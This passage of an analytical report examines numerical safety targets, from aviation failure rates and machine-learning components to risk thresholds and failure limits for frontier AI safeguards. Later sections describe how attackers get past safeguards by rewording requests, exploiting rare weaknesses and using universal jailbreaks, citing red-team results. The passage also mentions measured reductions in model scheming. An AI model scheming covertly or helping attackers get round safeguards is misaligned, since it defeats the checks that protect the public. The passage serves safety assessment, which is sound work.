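The 737 MAX is a better counterexample to Downer's argument. It was a modified version of an aircraft that airlines had flown since the 1960s, which is about as much service and as little change as a manufacturer could offer. Downer could correctly answer that MCAS was new and that the older 737s had provided no experience of it, but someone still has to work out which changes are important before the aircraft flies. A small software change can matter more than a new wing, and no one can tell which changes matter from the hours flown by earlier models.

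FAA guidance lets engineers support an assumption in a safety assessment with experience of similar equipment, if they account for differences in design, use and environment. The NTSB criticised Boeing and its suppliers for failing to make that comparison for the battery. Making it might have shown them that their experience with industrial cells did not apply.

Downer is persuasive about where confidence in the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from, but his argument is weaker against analysis in general. The ETOPS programme needed both service records and analysis. The FAA learned from service records how often engines shut down, but before any airline had flown a twin-engine aircraft three hours from an airport, those records alone could not show whether such flights were safe. The FAA used a risk model to extrapolate from its measurements on shorter routes, then kept counting shutdowns after it allowed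 the longer ones.

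## Numerical targets for machine learning in aircraft and vehicles, to 2026

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), warns that engineers may be unable to describe such behaviour fully through requirements, and DO-178's methods check software against its requirements. But developers of these models routinely measure how often a model is wrong on inputs that were not in its training data, which developers of ordinary software seldom do. This error rate resembles a failure rate, and engineers have begun trying to fit it into the probability bands.

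### Errors per image and failures per hour

A 2025 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compares the 97.0 per cent accuracy of the best model on a standard image-recognition test with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that engineers commonly expect of safety-critical systems. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the accuracy is a share of images and aviation's 10⁻⁹ is a rate per flight hour. Even so, the report is probably right that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap, and that engineers must therefore design systems that are more reliable than their learned parts.

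Multiplying a model's error rate per image by the number of images per hour does not show how the errors are spread over time. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a model with a 3 per cent error rate gets 1,080 of them wrong. If those are single images scattered through the hour, the system can ignore most of them by waiting a tenth of a second for the next image. But a model with the same test score might get all 1,080 wrong in a row, over 108 seconds, because the sun is shining into the lens.

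A more useful conversion starts from the situations in which the function has to work:

failures per hour = situations per hour × chance of failure in each situation

For a system that reads signs, a situation is a single approach to a sign. The chance of failure depends on how the model's errors cluster during the approach, which a test on unrelated images does not measure.

### A missed runway sign

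Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through such a conversion from start to finish. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, believes the paper is the first to do this systematically. Its example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and if a neural network detects a "No Entry" sign, which marks a restricted area, the system alerts the crew. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

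Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert is a second layer of protection, and failing to give it is only a minor failure condition. Pai takes most of the safety assessment from an earlier study of the same system. The steps from the safety objective to the network are as follows.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Limit for a minor failure condition | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| The same limit over an average flight of four hours | 4 × 10⁻³ per flight |
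| Part of it allotted to signs the system misses | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| Limit for each sign, at two signs per flight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Images the network examines on each approach | 12 |
| Images in which it must find the sign before the system accepts it | 6 |
| Highest miss rate per image that meets the limit | 0.124 |
| Miss rate Pai requires | 0.1 |

The system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If misses are independent and each has probability p = 0.1, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. A system can therefore fail on only about one sign in 20,000 even though its network misses the sign in one image in ten. The National Academies recommend this kind of design.

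The result is sensitive to seemingly minor choices about the allowed miss rate and the number of detections required to accept a sign. The earlier study allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections. By Pai's formula, that system would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Pai also estimates how much test data a developer would need. To distinguish a miss rate of 0.1 from one of 0.124, Pai allows an error of half the difference, 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. This requires 26,393 independent images drawn from the conditions the aircraft will meet. The formula makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, so the estimate is pessimistic and other methods might need fewer images.

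### Twelve images of the same sign

The assumption that the 12 images are independent is weak, because they all show the same sign, in the same light, through the same lens. The paper assumes a taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who reacts in three seconds, firm braking and a sign that the camera must detect from up to 85 metres away. By these figures, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, which leaves the network little more than a second to examine the images.

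Suppose one sign in 100 is so dirty or badly lit that the network misses it in 90 per cent of images, and that its miss rate on the rest is about 9 per cent. The average is still 0.1, so the network meets Pai's requirement. But the system misses almost all of the bad signs, so its overall chance of missing a sign is about 1 in 100, or 50 times the limit. To meet the limit, fewer than about one sign in 5,000 could be this bad. Eckhardt and Lee's result about separately written programs applies here too, with the 12 images in place of the programs.

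Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence serves only to set the requirements, which developers must verify with realistic, correlated sequences of images. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the network's best and worst possible behaviour, so a network verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety objective.

I think this works for one of Pai's requirements but not for another. Pai requires that the complete function miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs, and a developer can test this directly on real approaches without assuming anything about the images. But the network in the example above would pass the other requirement, which allows at most 0.1 misses per image. A developer might well test only that second requirement, because single images are much easier to collect than approaches to thousands of different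 signs.

The direct test is still feasible. By the 3/T bound, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would be enough for 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year and passing one sign every two hours, would make that many approaches in four days. Someone would have to compare the alerts with a map of the signs, because the system keeps no record of signs it does not detect.

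Pai also assumes that the camera works properly, that nothing else on the airfield resembles the sign, and that no data are corrupted on the way to the network. The method does not yet cover false alarms, and Pai says this omission makes the present requirements too optimistic.

The example is also easy, because the FAA doesn't ask manufacturers to prove the figure for a minor failure condition. For a major condition, the limit would be 100 times lower. If the images were independent, a developer could meet it by reducing the miss rate per image from about 12 per cent to 6 per cent. In reality, the developer would also have to ensure that fewer than about one sign in 500,000 was consistently hard to see, and couldn't show that by improving the average score.

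### Whether the failures are random at all

A trained network that no longer learns gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its errors are systematic. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that methods built for random hardware failures, including fault trees, are therefore unsuitable for AI. Measuring the rate of failures would not uncover the design problems behind them. Khlaaf recommends adapting broader schemes such as MIL-STD-882E, and asks developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work before anyone assesses its risk.

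Pai replies, as Ladkin did for ordinary software, that a system that gives fixed answers still has a failure rate when its inputs arrive at random. Pai includes this rate in the fault tree as a basic event alongside random hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Pai's probability is defined only for a stated mixture of images, and Khlaaf wants developers to state that mixture first. If an airport repaints its signs or installs new lighting, the probability changes even if the network stays the same. Khlaaf is right that engineers could not learn from the rate alone that the signs need cleaning; they would have to look at which signs the network missed.

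Khlaaf also uses probability bands. In an illustrative entry, the paper rates the hazard of biased output from a language model as "Occasional", between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, but does not specify whether this is the probability per answer or over the model's life.

### What regulators ask for

EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning takes an approach close to Pai's. If an applicant has to show by calculation that a system is safe, the performance measurements for its learned component should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the component's failure modes. EASA would therefore give a learned component a failure probability, although DO-178 gives none to ordinary software. The paper doesn't set a new numerical target, because the target still depends on the severity of the failure condition.

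In EASA's suggested method, the applicant measures the model's error on the data used to build it and adds a margin for how much worse it may do on new data. The applicant then converts the total into a probability of failure and works out how the surrounding software changes it. EASA cautions that these error rates are averages. If one image in 20 is foggy, a model with a 1 per cent error rate might be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time in clear weather and 10.5 per cent in fog. EASA therefore wants applicants to look for conditions in which the error is high and restrict the system's use or protect against them. In a footnote, it acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

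At first, EASA will not accept learned components that contain anything developed to level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. The strictest limit such a component would normally face is therefore the one for major conditions, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. EASA cites limited experience and a lack of agreed methods, but the restriction also keeps learned components roughly within the range of failure rates that testing can check.

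Applicants can sometimes claim a lower assurance level for redundant parts, but not for parts inside a learned component. If they duplicate a function to make it more reliable, EASA expects them to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. Two networks trained on the same photographs might well make correlated errors.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes these as technology-independent requirements for areas such as transparency and human oversight, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations where the human user may be absent.

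For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed the evidence it expects, including representative data, robustness tests and monitoring after deployment, but gave no failure probability. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular domains.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools or processes for meeting many of these objectives, so applicants still have to find their own. EASA managed a research project that looked for concrete methods, including ways to guarantee how well a model will perform on new data.

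Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard. Pai, whose work has informed their committees, expects that learned components will need both an assurance level and a numerical target, but the committees had published nothing when Pai's paper appeared in 2025. The FAA has a roadmap for AI safety and has joined the committees in studying example uses. Its current guidance on system safety excludes software from the probability calculation.

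In its draft third edition of IEC 61508, the IEC is more cautious than EASA about the hardest cases. The draft divides AI software into three classes. Developers could use the standard's safety integrity levels for the first two, but could not use them to claim a failure probability for a model in the third.

### Crashes per mile

Operators of driverless taxis can also check a learned system by counting crashes, as airlines count engine shutdowns. The natural comparison is with human drivers, and how informative it is depends on the severity of the crashes.

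Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, one serious-injury crash per 5 million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The fatal-crash rate is roughly the American one, and the other two are illustrative. The table shows what a fleet could establish after 100 million miles. The third column gives the highest number of crashes for which human-level driving would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing that many crashes or fewer. The last column gives the improvement over human drivers that the fleet would need for a 95 per cent chance of staying within that number.

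| Crash | Expected at the human rate | Count that would show the fleet is safer | Improvement reliably revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 300 | 271 or fewer | 18% |
| Serious injury | 20 | 12 or fewer | 62% |
| Fatal | 1 | No count is low enough | None |

Data from a fleet of this size are therefore enough to detect a modest difference in injury crashes and a large one in serious-injury crashes. But they cannot show a lower rate of fatal crashes, even with no fatal crashes recorded, because human drivers would have a 37 per cent chance of covering the same distance without one. Ruling out the human rate would take 300 million miles with no fatal crash. If the taxis had fatal crashes at half the human rate, the operator would need more than 3 billion miles to show it reliably.

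The most precise comparison has the least reliable benchmark, because people do not report every minor crash and a taxi company chooses its streets and speeds. If unreported crashes or easier roads could change the human figure by 30 per cent, a statistical precision of 18 per cent is of little use. Deaths are much harder to miss, but there are too few of them for a precise comparison.

An operator could estimate fatal crashes from injury crashes, as Short estimated unsafe signal failures from accidents. This assumes the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for software as for people. Human drivers kill people partly by speeding and driving drunk, which the software should not do, but the software might have a rare fault that only matters at high speed.

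The human rate is also a lenient target by aviation's standards. At an average of 25 miles an hour, one fatal crash per 100 million miles is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. British regulators in the 1960s allowed less than half that rate for all of an aircraft's systems combined, though the figure for cars includes every cause of a crash, not only equipment failures.

A crash rate also measures the performance of the whole service. A taxi may avoid a crash because its network recognised a cyclist, because a second sensor corrected the network, or because the cyclist braked. The operator therefore cannot calculate from the crash rate the network failure rate that Pai or EASA would enter in a fault tree.

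The operator may also change the software before the fleet has driven enough miles to test it. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would take five years to cover 300 million miles. If the operator retrained the network every three months, each version would drive about 15 million miles. Human drivers would have three serious-injury crashes over that distance, and probably no fatal ones.

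## Proposals for numerical targets for frontier AI safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Operators of driverless taxis can compare them with human drivers, who crash often enough that their crash rate can be measured. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have no such record for the harms that worry them most, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help. Researchers have still proposed numerical limits, or methods for setting them. Different proposals would limit the yearly probability of a harm, how much AI may add to an existing risk, or how often a safeguard may fail.

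### Limits on the yearly probability of a harm

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood of a given harm, like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds.

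Their reason is that harm depends not only on a model's ability but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. If a company chooses one capability threshold for biology and another for hacking without estimating risk, the two may allow very different amounts of harm. A limit in deaths or dollars a year would put both on the same scale. It would also stop the company from deciding what is acceptable only after seeing an estimate.

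To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, analysts map the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁴ successful attacks a year, and 50 groups a year would try. The groups' average chance of success must then be no more than two in a million. If analysts judge that a model with a certain level of virology knowledge would raise the average above that, that level becomes the capability threshold.

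The weak point is the analysts' judgement, because evaluators can measure what a model knows about virology but have no reliable way to convert a test score into a two-in-a-million chance of a successful attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model. Koessler and colleagues accept this difficulty, so until estimates improve, they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company could then keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax according to the risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust that estimate.

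Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators in other industries chose their numerical limits, but do not propose one for AI. Most of these regulators seem to have copied another industry or country. Many set the limit for each member of the public at a one-in-a-million chance of death a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people at once, the acceptable probability ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable and 10⁻⁶ as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels use 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹. An AI regulator copying one of these acceptable probabilities could therefore choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

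Copying the limit for individuals would be a mistake. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would meet that limit, because each person's own risk would be one in a million. That averages about 8,000 deaths a year, but the deaths would all come at once, and humanity could not recover.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if analysts treat human extinction as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite, and no probability band is low enough. They turn to the British principle that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer can act on this principle, but judging whether a cost is disproportionate is also difficult if the harm has no finite value.

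The effect of a yearly limit also depends on which harms it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The FAA replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and almost none from gas or blast would have failed under the old rule but would pass under the new one. For AI, one limit for all deaths would similarly let a developer accept more risk from hacking if it accepted less from biology.

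The period over which harms are counted also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit companies' planning, but point out that a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon. A developer who counted only harms within a year of release would leave out that attack.

Campos et al. (2025) go further by turning a risk tolerance into indicators and control targets that a company can track. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this framework as an adaptation of practice in nuclear power and aviation. For example, a company might decide that once a model passes a certain score on a biology test, its safeguards must stop 999 dangerous requests in 1,000. An auditor could check both figures, which is an advantage over a tolerance that appears only in a policy document. However, to show that 999 in 1,000 is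 enough to keep attacks below the tolerance, the company would still need the same uncertain model of how attacks happen.

### Limits on the increase in risk

For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the increase that AI causes. A limit on all cyberattacks would hold developers responsible for many that did not involve their models.

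As an illustration, Koessler and colleagues describe a company that accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using its model's instructions. That increase could be absolute or relative. If the existing risk is 1 per cent a year, an increase of 0.01 percentage points adds one chance in 10,000, while an increase of 0.01 per cent of the existing risk adds one in a million. They ask for absolute figures, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

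Developers also disagree about what to measure the increase from. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some compare a model with human performance or with an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can grow without anyone exceeding the limit. If each model may add up to 10 per cent to its predecessor's risk, the risk after ten releases at that limit is 2.6 times the original. A fixed allowance per release has the same weakness, since 20 releases that each add 10⁻⁴ harms a year together add 2 × 10⁻³.

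European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they allow no increase in risk. A new train control system must be at least as safe as the best current ones, so the baseline can only get safer. AI developers who allow a small increase in risk each time lack this protection, because the increases can add up.

A fixed baseline, such as the world before general-purpose AI, would prevent the drift, but it would become harder to estimate each year because nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without the models. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others are about to do the same.

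### Limits on a safeguard's failures

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's real failure rate, without seeing inside the model, and compare it with the acceptable probability. They want to separate the choice of an acceptable risk, which is a value judgement with consequences for legal liability, from the engineering question of whether a system meets it. They criticise the EU's AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's convention on AI for requiring or recommending risk control without defining acceptable risk numerically.

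Levy and Perl give no figure for frontier AI, and their case study is a car's automatic braking system. The statistical method they adopt makes small random changes to an input and measures how often the system's answer becomes wrong. It deliberately excludes attacks. This is reasonable for a brake, because pedestrians do not try to evade the camera, but people who want help with a weapon do search for wording that gets past a safeguard. Levy and Perl's division of labour between the authority and the testers would suit AI safeguards, but their test measures failures caused by random changes rather than by deliberate attacks.

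They also present aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit as proof that regulators can set verifiable limits for highly complex systems. This precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the limit excludes software and testing cannot confirm that a system meets it.

Feakins and colleagues compare AI companies' own safety levels with the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508. Anthropic has "AI Safety Levels" and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and both companies add safeguards as a model's abilities grow. The main difference Feakins and colleagues identify is that industry standards support SILs, whereas the companies' levels are voluntary. They think equivalent standards for AI could be useful, despite long-standing reservations about SILs, but do not suggest failure rates for them.

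Without failure rates, such levels would be close to what Redmill defended, a ranking of how carefully to work. They would avoid claiming a rate that nobody has measured, but a regulator could not tell whether the strictest level was strict enough.

Feakins and colleagues cite one measured improvement. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method could reduce the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If these were failures per demand, the improvement would span the whole SIL 1 band. But the figures cover only the situations the researchers tested.

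In 2023, Khlaaf identified two obstacles to using SILs for AI. First, engineers choose a SIL based on the risk they can tolerate, which is hard to determine when nobody can quantify how often an AI system will fail. Second, they meet the SIL with methods such as static analysis (checking code without running it) and formal verification. These methods have no established equivalents for machine-learning models, whose designers decide how the models learn but not what they learn.

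Khlaaf also objects to assessing general-purpose models as a whole. Aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft, and there is no standard assessment for vehicles in general. This objection is weaker for a safeguard than for the model itself. A classifier that blocks advice on biological weapons has one function, even if people use the model for thousands of purposes, so the classifier is a better candidate for a numerical target.

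### An illustrative allocation

To set such a target, a regulator could start from a tolerable number of harms and work backwards, as the British did for Concorde. Suppose 100 groups a year make a serious attempt to get a model's help with a catastrophic attack. A group that gets past the safeguard goes on to cause the harm 1 per cent of the time, and the regulator tolerates 10⁻⁴ such harms a year, or one in 10,000 years. All three numbers are illustrative. The limit is:

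failure probability per attempt = tolerable harms per year ÷ (attempts per year × chance that a success leads to harm)

10⁻⁴ ÷ (100 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴

The safeguard may therefore fail in one attempt out of 10,000. The table shows how other inputs change the answer.

| Serious attempts a year | Chance that a success leads to harm | Tolerable harms a year | Failures allowed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
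| 100 | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 1% | 10⁻¹¹ | 1 in 100 billion |

The last two rows use the loosest and strictest acceptable limits that Koessler and colleagues report for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Even the looser limit requires a safeguard with a failure probability ten times lower than IEC's lower limit of 10⁻⁵ per demand. The first row uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the level at which such a risk is unacceptable under the British transport rules.

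One attempt can include many queries. If a group rewords its request 50 times, and each version has a separate chance of getting through, the safeguard must fail on no more than about two queries in a million to meet the limit of one failure per 10,000 attempts.

The choice of units can also make the safeguard sound better than it is. On IEC's scale of failures per demand, 10⁻⁴ is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But a safeguard that faces 100 demands a year belongs on IEC's hourly scale. At 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, it would fail 0.01 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is only SIL 1.

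Developers can get some information about the number of attempts by counting the requests their classifiers flag and the accounts they close. They cannot count the attempts they miss, and they often cannot tell a terrorist from a student or a novelist. Governments may know more about which groups are trying. Koessler and colleagues note that risk estimates are poor partly because companies know how people use the models, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points.

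If no group has yet caused such a harm with a model's help, analysts have no record from which to calculate the chance that a success leads to harm. They could divide the path into steps, and Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each one. For a biological weapon, the steps might be forming the plan, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Few experts could confidently tell a 40 per cent chance of success at each step from a 60 per cent chance, but the whole chain would succeed about 1 per cent of the time at 40 per cent per step and almost 8 per cent of the time at 60 per cent.

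Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that the steps are independent. A group with the skill to grow a pathogen probably has the skill to prepare it too, so the true chance could be much higher than the product of the average chances. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

No amount of data could supply the tolerable number of harms, because that is a decision about what people should have to accept.

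Aviation's count of 100 failure conditions was a guess too, but the British regulators could look up the accident rate they started from, and fleet records later showed that aircraft met the overall target. In the AI example, 100 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of harm, would produce one catastrophe a year on average if the safeguard never worked, but nobody can look up that rate. If a dangerous model had been available without safeguards for three years and no catastrophe had followed, the 3/T bound would put the rate below one a year with 95 per cent confidence. The bound would not apply to a more capable model released the following year.

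Attackers also choose their targets, so the number of attempts on one company's model depends on how good every company's safeguards are, whereas an engine part does not fail more often because a rival's engine is better built. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models and the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ covers them all. If each of the 100 groups tries only one company, each safeguard may fail once in 10,000 attempts. If every group tries all five, each safeguard may fail only once in 50,000. If one company's safeguard fails half the time, the total is far above the tolerance, however good the other four are.

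Finally, the regulator has to divide the total among kinds of harm. If there were ten kinds with equal shares, each would get 10⁻⁵ a year. This division would be arbitrary, like that of Concorde's allowance, but it would be just as useful to teams that work separately on biology and on hacking.

### The case against a number

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which shares its title with the paper by Koessler and colleagues, reports the main objections from a discussion at the AI Action Summit, without saying who raised them. The group included experts from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Participants objected that frontier systems are new and constantly changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many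 ways to estimate. They also thought thresholds are useful only when someone can assess a system against them.

Other participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Touzet and colleagues date the first systematic use of probabilities there to a 1975 US study of reactor safety, which combined fault trees with diagrams of how accidents could unfold. This is a good reply if the objection is only that AI has had few disasters, because regulators can estimate the probability of a meltdown before one happens. But reactor analysts could build their estimates from the failure rates of components such as pumps and valves, many of which they could test, and AI developers have no comparable data.

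A numerical limit could also make the estimates worse. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company with a threshold to meet will produce a low estimate, and that the uncertainty will make it hard to challenge. They suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. If each assessor saw only one step of an attack, they would also find it harder to steer the total towards a desired answer. These are sensible precautions against bias, but honest assessors could still be wrong by a factor of 100.

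The summit's participants were also wary of using the same standard for every danger, because analysts have plenty of evidence about cybercrime but very little about AI systems that act on their own. Under a common limit, an estimate based on thousands of crimes would count as no firmer than one based on a few experts' opinions. Participants also warned that figures can obscure how much a threshold depends on value judgments. This is a fair warning about presentation, but capability thresholds obscure those judgments at least as much.

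The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme offers an alternative. It requires verifiable evidence, such as a measurement or a pressure test, to certify a submarine's hull. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Navy does not use probabilistic assessments for this purpose because nobody can verify them. Engineers do use them for some new technologies, such as lithium-ion batteries, when verifiable evidence does not yet exist.

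This approach would avoid invented failure rates, but AI developers cannot yet adopt it. A naval engineer knows what pressure the hull must withstand and can calculate from physical laws whether it will. Developers do not specify a model's behaviour by hand, so they cannot give a similar guarantee. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined combine firm requirements with probability estimates. They recommend the same for AI, along with research into systems that developers could prove safe.

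### What the EU and the companies require

European law contains one numerical threshold for general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider the threshold useful as a first filter, because anyone with the training records can calculate the number of operations, but do not think regulators should use it to decide whether a model is safe. Two models trained with equal computing power may have very different safeguards.

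The EU's 2025 code of practice for such models deals with risk more directly. Ziosi and colleagues write that it requires developers to decide in advance what risk they will accept and to leave a safety margin. The margin has to cover changes in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and the chance that someone will get round the safeguards. Developers may express their estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical", so they can comply without stating a probability. It is hard to see, though, how an auditor would check the size of a margin below "moderate". The code's quantitative example leaves the probability as "X-Y%", much as the Department of Defense left the number blank in its sample limit for catastrophic accidents.

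The companies' own commitments do not require numerical targets either. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by a model's capabilities instead of estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues found that year that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood of harm. The researchers regard Google's 2018 promise to proceed with a risky application only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" as a very vague risk threshold.

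In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still describe capability thresholds as the usual practice. Meta may stop a release or further development when a model crosses one, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Companies often leave out the safety margins that the EU code requires. They also tend to assess whether a capability could lead to harm but not how likely that harm is, so two companies with similar-sounding thresholds may accept quite different risks.

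### Who should set the number

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define them. A company gains the revenue from a release, while most of the people it could harm have no say in the decision. Levy and Perl would also have a public authority set the thresholds. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance that policymakers have already set. The participants at the AI Action Summit also wanted civil society, academics and the public to take part.

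In all these proposals, as in civil aviation, the developer does the calculation but does not choose the limit. It is less clear which government would choose it, because a model could harm people in any country. Levy and Perl also noted that the United States had no binding federal legislation on AI as of early 2026.

For now, the companies' arrangements are more like MIL-STD-882, under which an official of the organisation that wants the equipment accepts the risk. Under that standard, a users' representative must also agree to the higher risks, but AI companies have no equivalent.

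Koessler and colleagues suggest using a threshold to bring in an outsider without relying too heavily on the risk estimate. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company would have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. As in the military's matrix, the estimated risk would determine who decides. An estimate ten times too high would make the regulator review a release unnecessarily, but with one ten times too low, a dangerous release might never reach the regulator. The threshold for notification should therefore be well below the level of risk that anyone considers unacceptable.

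## Whether the failure probability of an AI safeguard can be measured

A regulator that limited a safeguard to one failure in 10,000 attempts, the figure from the illustrative allocation, would also have to decide what evidence to accept. By the 3/T bound, 30,000 attempts without a failure would be enough for 95 per cent confidence. Sending a model that many automated requests costs fairly little, so this target looks easier to test than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

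The safeguard would have to be much better than the limit to pass. Even one that fails only once in 100,000 attempts has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in the test.

As with ordinary software, these figures hold only if the test attempts are independent and representative, and the safeguard stays the same afterwards. Attackers and developers undermine these assumptions.

### Attackers who choose and persist

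An attacker who fails can try again. If each try has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000 ≈ 63%

For such a patient attacker to have at most a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding overall, the safeguard could fail on no more than about one try in 100 million. The test would then need 300 million tries without a failure, instead of 30,000.

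Testers could instead count a whole campaign as one attempt. A campaign is everything a group does before it succeeds or gives up. This is closer to what the regulator cares about, but they would need 30,000 failed campaigns. If each takes 100 hours of skilled work, that is 3 million hours, or about 1,500 people working for a year.

Attackers also choose which requests to send. Suppose a safeguard blocks everything except one unusual kind of request, which makes up one in a million of the requests that the test samples from. The safeguard has a 97 per cent chance of passing the 30,000-request test, but an attacker who discovers the exception gets through every time.

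Other attackers can then use the same weakness, so the beta factor for failures across attackers may be close to 1. If someone discovers one such weakness a year and every attacker learns of it immediately, the safeguard's average chance of failure is at least the fraction of the year that the weakness stays open. To keep that fraction to one in 10,000, the developer would have to close the weakness within about 53 minutes.

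Finally, a developer that replaces its model every three months has to repeat the test each time or show that the changes do not affect the safeguard.

### What the tests have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team, a group that attacks systems in order to test them. AISI often measures how much effort a break takes, not how often one happens. For certain kinds of request, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. (A universal jailbreak is one approach that gets past a safeguard on most of the dangerous questions in a field.)

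The effort needed to break a model also depends on the subject of the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team described a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes on other harmful ones. He attributed improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. A developer therefore cannot assume that the next model will be harder to break, or use a result from biology to support a claim about hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

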